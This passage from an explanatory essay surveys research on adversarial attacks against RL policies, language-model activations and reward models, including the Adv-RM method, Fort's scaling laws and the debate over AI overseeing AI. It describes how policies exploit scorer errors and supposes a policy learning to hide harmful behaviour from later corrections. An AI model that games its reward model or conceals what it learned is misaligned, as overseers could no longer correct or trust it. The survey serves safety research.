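To find out how the adversary won, the researchers blindfolded the runner by replacing its view of the opponent with a typical starting position. The blindfolded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, though it lost to the normal blocker 78% of the time. The adversary had been winning through what the runner saw, without getting in its way. Odd behaviour alone was not enough, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of these games. (In a penalty shootout, such opponents won 30% to 50%, so that victim was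 less steady to begin with.)

Gleave and colleagues then tested whether dimension mattered by comparing two versions of a sumo wrestling game. The adversary controls 24 of the numbers that the victim observes when the wrestlers are humanoid robots, and 15 when they are four-legged "ants". The adversary won much less often as an ant, which fits the idea that more dimensions make a victim easier to attack.

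But the ant and humanoid bodies differ in stability as well as number of joints, as Gleave told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. A humanoid has to keep balancing, while an ant has a low centre of mass and stays up if it exerts a constant force. If an adversary disrupts both policies equally, the humanoid may therefore fall over and lose while the ant stays up. Filan suggested testing an ant adversary against a humanoid victim to separate the effects of stability and number of joints, but the team had only pre-trained victims and had not run that match.

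The linear calculation also fits the numbers poorly. Going from 15 to 24 dimensions increases the advantage of a worst-case change over a random one by a factor of √(24/15), or 1.26, which is small compared with the difference in win rates. The number of joints may understate the dimension, because the sumo victims have memory and respond to a whole sequence of postures. But this raises the dimension for both bodies, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

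Gleave also expected the attack to be hard if the adversary controlled only two coordinates. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that it could work in almost that setting. Their robot carries two boxes to a cart while a simulated human moves on the other side of a road that neither may cross. The robot observes 12 numbers, two of which are the human's position. It had trained beside a human who took random steps, and it scored close to the maximum of 6.

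A human trained to lower the robot's reward learned to loiter near the edge of the map, and the robot often froze when this happened. Average rewards fell by as much as 126%, dropping below zero because the robot receives a small penalty at every time step. Some adversaries worked on robots they had never trained against.

The cause seems to have been the robot's limited experience with humans near the edge, which a human taking random steps rarely reaches. Lim and Soh trained new robots beside a human who kept walking in one direction for several steps at a time and so covered more of the map. None of the 15 adversaries had a clear effect on these robots, and every robot's average reward stayed above 5.2.

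High dimension is therefore not necessary for this kind of failure, but it may make the remedy harder. Covering two coordinates in ten steps each takes 100 positions, while covering 24 coordinates as finely takes 10²⁴. Lim and Soh doubt that training can cover the space so thoroughly in more complex settings.

### Counting the dimensions an attacker controls

Fort (2023) varied the number of dimensions much more directly in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. Each token's embedding, which the paper calls an activation, is a list of d numbers. The attacker could add anything to the embeddings of the first few tokens, and tried to make the model continue with an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. Fort measured control by the longest sequence that the attack could force half the time.

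This length grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controlled. The table gives the results per controlled token.

| Model | Activations per token (d) | Output tokens forced | Activations needed per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
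| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26 |

Fort stresses that the last column is steady within the Pythia family, whose models differ in size by a factor of 40. It varies more across families. Three of the models have 2,048 activations per token, but the number of tokens an attacker can force varies threefold between them, so that number depends on more than dimension.

Fort's test avoids this problem by using a single model, Pythia-1.4B. It restricted the attacker to a random half, quarter or eighth of the activations while keeping the kind of text and the search method the same, and the attacker's control fell in proportion. This is the only experiment on policies or language models discussed here that isolates the number of dimensions an attacker controls.

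Fort's experiment doesn't test whether small changes are enough, because the attacker could make changes of any size. With k adjustable numbers, one can usually satisfy about k linear equations if the solution can be any size, and the proportional law seems to reflect the same fact. The law shows that more dimensions let an attacker dictate more of the output, but not that the shortest harmful change gets shorter, which is what the theorems about images concern. Fort lists attacks with a size limit as future work.

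A policy can't set a scorer's activations directly, so Fort's experiment with ordinary tokens is closer to this case. The attack took a 40-token text and tried every token in the vocabulary at each of the first few positions in turn. It needed about eight chosen tokens to force one output token from Pythia-70M, whereas controlling one token's activations was enough to force 24.

The gap nearly disappears when Fort measures both attacks in bits. The token attack used about 8 bits of input for each bit of output it controlled, and the activation attack used about 22. Fort takes this as support for the view that vulnerability comes from having many more input dimensions than output dimensions. The activation figure counts all 16 bits of every activation, though Fort doubts the model uses them all. If only six of them mattered, the two figures would match.

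A reward model is an extreme case of this mismatch, since it reads perhaps 1,000 tokens and returns one number. If eight bits of input could control one bit of a reward model's output too, fewer than ten freely chosen tokens could set a 16-bit score. This is a long extrapolation from a small model and random text, but it suggests why a reward model might be easy to manipulate. The estimate doesn't show whether training would find those tokens.

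### A policy that looks for a reward model's errors

Bukharin and colleagues did train a policy to find them. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a second one, R₂. The policy starts as an ordinary 8-billion-parameter language model, and reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that maximise

R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ rates the answer above the starting model's average for that prompt. They set λ to between 8 and 12, which pushes the policy strongly toward answers that R₂ considers terrible. The second model is there to stand in for human judgement, because people can't check every answer during training.

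An attack succeeded if the target scored the policy's answer higher than another answer but the judges preferred the other one. The table gives success rates with human judges, who saw 50 samples per method. It includes two methods for comparison. "Ordinary over-optimisation" trains a policy on the target's score alone for three times as many steps as gave the best results, and "synonym swaps" replaces words in a normal answer with synonyms.

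| Target reward model | Adv-RM | Ordinary over-optimisation | Synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The choice of judge affected Adv-RM's measured success rate most for the 70-billion-parameter target, where it was 71% with one language model as judge and 24% with another. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that adversarial answers fool such judges too.

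The three reward models made crude errors. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. These are all large changes to a good answer, so they are poor analogues of an imperceptible change to a photograph. They are broad habits that raise the score on many prompts, which one would expect training to produce.

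The synonym swaps are closer to the usual idea of an adversarial input, and they mostly failed. This is weak evidence that overrated answers do not lie within a few words of nearly every good one. But the attack tried only 100 variants per answer and allowed only synonyms, so a better search could find overrated answers closer to the good ones.

Ordinary training on the score exposed far fewer of the scorer's errors than the policy built to look for them. The over-optimised policies often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. A scorer can therefore have serious errors that training on its score rarely reaches. However, those runs lasted only 240 steps, and longer or less restrained training might reach more of these errors.

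The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between reward models, unlike many attacks on image classifiers. This is partly because the 70-billion-parameter model served as R₂ in the attacks on the other two, so those attacks were designed to find answers that it would reject. The paper acknowledges that the method also can't find errors that both reward models share.

Adv-RM shows that a policy can find a scorer's errors, but not why those errors exist, because Bukharin and colleagues never varied answer length or any other dimension. Measuring how much training it takes to exploit the same scorer with answers of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens would give better evidence about the cause.

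### Whether better training removes the errors

Davis quotes a 2018 exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed about whether such errors would last. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learns, meaning inputs that look typical of the training data but get a label nobody intended. He predicted that by the time anyone was trying to build general AI with competitive supervised learning, it would still have squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

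Christiano replied that classifying every perturbed image correctly probably takes a larger network, and so more data, than classifying most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

The two predictions are partly compatible, because "enough" could be more than anyone can supply. The results on images partly support both. Smooth fits seem to need larger networks, as Christiano guessed, and training on unlimited data made the quadratic network on concentric spheres perfect. But training on a fixed set of a million points did not, and even 50 million extra images did not make a CIFAR-10 network fully robust.

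Davis, who claims no expertise in the field, leans toward Christiano's view, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues found that changes designed to fool adversarially trained networks also alter what people see. To Davis, this suggests that squiggles come mostly from fragile features and high-dimensional geometry, and that better and perhaps more resource-intensive methods can remove them.

A reader of Davis's essay objected that adversarial training needs a list of allowed attacks and a correct label for each attacked input. For photographs, one can assume that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. But a policy that may produce any output isn't limited to small changes from labelled examples, so people would have to judge its strange outputs directly. That is slow, and some of those outputs may fool people too.

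The same disagreement arises over plans to use one AI system to oversee another. Some alignment researchers argue that these plans are fragile by default, because training a system on an overseer's score constantly pushes it to exploit the overseer's mistakes, and exploiting a network has usually been much easier than building one. Even a highly capable overseer doesn't seem to be enough. In 2022 Wang and colleagues used less than 14% of the computation that went into training the Go program KataGo to train an opponent that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo.

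The main objection is that the scorer only has to be right about the answers the current policy gives. When the policy starts to exploit an error, people see the bad answers, mark them down and retrain the scorer, and the penalty for drifting slows the policy in the meantime. On this view, a fragile scorer requires extra human labels but does not ruin the result.

Those who worry about overseers accept much of this for present systems. But they doubt that human corrections will keep up when training runs are longer and answers are harder to judge. By then, the policy may have learned something harmful that later corrections only teach it to hide. One proposed safeguard is to return the policy to its last checkpoint whenever the scorer changes, so that it never keeps what it learned from a bad reward. Their opponents reply that exploiting a scorer mostly produces useless answers, and that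 developers have a strong commercial reason to notice and fix these early.

Repeated retraining is practical only if each correction removes a whole family of errors rather than just those nearby. The quadratic network's errors all came from 500 numbers, so a few hundred well-chosen corrections might fix them all. If each correction fixed a scorer only within a distance of 0.5, covering a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions would take more than 10¹⁵⁰ corrections.

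The few experiments with repeated retraining have had mixed results. Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against its adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary then won at least as often as the first had. But it won by lying where the runner would trip over it, so the retraining may have removed the visual confusion and left an ordinary weakness.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial answers to the reward model's training data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. A policy could then train on the new reward model for two to three times as many steps before its answers got worse. The method took three times the usual amount of computation. So few examples could not have covered the space of possible answers, so the corrections must have generalised to other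 errors of the same kind. But adding more adversarial examples made the results worse, and a different method of attack might still succeed.
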